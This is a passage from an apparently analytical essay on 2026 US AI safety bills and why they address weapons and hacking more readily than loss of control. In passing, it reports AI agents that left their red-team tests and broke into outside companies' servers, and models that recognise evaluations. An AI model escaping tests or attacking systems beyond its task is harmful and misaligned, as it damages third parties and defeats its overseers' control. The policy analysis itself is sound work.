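They changed the wording of the proposals less. Lieu and Moran's bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Lieu could argue that the exclusion ends when a model leaves the test, because the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But in late November he was still promoting a bill that left this open. The exclusion is sensible in purpose,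 since testers couldn't work if every bad act they provoked were a reportable incident, and California's deception clause has a similar purpose. The wording looks more like a drafting error than an attempt to keep misalignment out of the law.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. In June it suggested that an agency might act when an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" in any of the four categories. By October, after the company had found three break-ins by its own models, the draft bill required the risk to be imminent. The reported grounds for blocking a model still included loss of control but no longer included automated research. The company had described automated research mainly as amplifying the other risks, so its removal may not mean much.

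Trahan's outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, released on 19 November, is the clearest sign that the gap is narrowing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Crowell & Moring expect the breaches to push Congress towards cybersecurity. They list two bills that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, and another that would have the government write security standards for organisations that use agents.

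The lawsuit bills would give people a remedy for one kind of misalignment, hacking, which the law has recognised as a harm for decades. Nobody on the list proposes a right to sue over an AI system that deceived its developer. Misalignment has entered these bills most easily where it resembles an offence that lawyers already know, as one would expect if legibility explains the policy imbalance. However, five months is a short time in which to judge Congress, and Trahan's outline did not yet have bill text.

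### Cruz's description of the Senate bill

The best evidence for framing in 2026 is a social media post by Cruz. By 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, he had written that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, also quotes Klobuchar, who was describing the same draft but spoke more broadly of "the risks posed by AI systems".

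Measurability doesn't easily explain Cruz's choice. The bill reportedly centred on a duty of care, which requires no measurement and covers misalignment as well as misuse. If Cruz had wanted the most measurable danger, he would have mentioned cyberattacks, which testers can simulate and which had been in the news all summer. Nuclear weapons are a poor choice by that standard, since even OpenAI's framework has no full threshold for them.

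Mentioning biological and nuclear weapons has other advantages for a senator. Most people understand them, almost nobody will defend them, and the government already has agencies and treaties for both. The existing agencies and treaties are a matter of legibility as well as framing, because they give regulators categories to work with. Cruz gave no reason for his wording, so we can't know which advantage he had in mind, if any.

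The post is also weak evidence about the bill. The draft may cover far more than he mentioned, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that in November he spoke only of finding common ground on "catastrophic risk", without giving examples. But his post shows that a leading legislator could still describe AI risk entirely in terms of weapons in a year when the best-known incidents involved agents that left their tests and attacked outside companies nobody had told them to target. It does not show that safety advocates prompted him to describe it that way.

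### Beliefs, industry and party

Some of the reluctance at the top of the government probably comes from doubt that loss of control is likely. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. A president who holds that view has little reason to sign a law against loss of control, however well it defines the term. Cruz may have chosen his words with the White House in mind, but his post could have come before Trump's remark.

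Party is a worse guide. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) counts three Republicans and three Democrats among that bill's original sponsors, and the AI Kill Switch Act has one of each. Including Hawley's bill, at least three Republicans have been the first or second sponsor listed on legislation about loss of control. Party may matter more for which bills pass. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, but her version would also let states keep stricter laws, which he had tried to prevent, so his hesitation may have nothing to do with misalignment.

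Industry interest explains the weakness of a proposal better than its choice of risks. Anthropic included loss of control and wanted risk reports to cover models it uses internally. A company trying to keep regulators out of its laboratory would have left out both. Anthropic's interests are easier to see in the draft bill's procedure, which would take the power to suspend a model away from every federal agency but one. The bill would also override some state laws. It was drafted a few months after the Pentagon banned the company and the Commerce Department forced its best models offline. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

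The word "imminent" applies to every risk in Anthropic's draft, but it would be harder to satisfy for loss of control. To block a model over bioweapons, the Commerce Department could show a judge that the model gives novices usable help and that people have tried such attacks before. For loss of control, it could show that the model can escape, but the company's lawyers would answer that the model had never tried to, and the department would have to predict its behaviour. A company could therefore benefit from the measurement problem just by proposing a high standard of proof, without any framing.

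### Which explanation fits better

Legibility explains the 2026 proposals better than deliberate framing does, if legibility means more than the ability to assign a number. Authors who fear loss of control name it openly but have much less to propose about it than about pathogens or hacking. The same thing happened in Europe under different politics. After the break-ins, some legislators placed misalignment under the familiar category of hacking. Legibility does not explain why the FRONTIER Act omits California's planning duty, and its prediction about numerical thresholds remains largely untested in Congress.

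These texts offer little evidence that deliberate framing by advocates explains the policy imbalance. Framing may have had more influence in 2023, when legislators were forming their first impressions, and Cruz's post suggests that those impressions last. Advocates may also have done their persuading in private meetings, which published bills wouldn't show, but they can't have tried very hard to keep loss of control out, because nearly every text includes it.

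Another weakness in the usual evidence for legibility is that people partly chose what became measurable. In March 2023, the group now called METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. So a usable test of one ability linked to loss of control existed before Amodei testified, yet he still asked for misuse tests to take priority. Funders and companies then paid for years of work on biology, from small exercises with chatbots to controlled trials with hundreds of people. By 2026, drafters had evidence on bioweapons to cite, partly because somebody had decided in 2023 that bioweapons mattered most.

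Even so, the measurement gap is real. More funding in 2023 would have produced more test scenarios and runs, but models would still recognise some of the tests, and passing them all would still be weak evidence that a model is aligned.

Current proposals would affect which risks become measurable next. Anthropic recommends that governments direct their AI safety institutes to develop and maintain cyber evaluations, but makes no equally specific request for loss of control. If legislators did only that, cyber misuse would be even easier to regulate in 2029, and misalignment would look even vaguer by comparison. The FRONTIER Act could have the opposite effect. Evaluators could not get a licence under it without some method for judging loss of control, so companies that wanted the work would have a reason to invent one.
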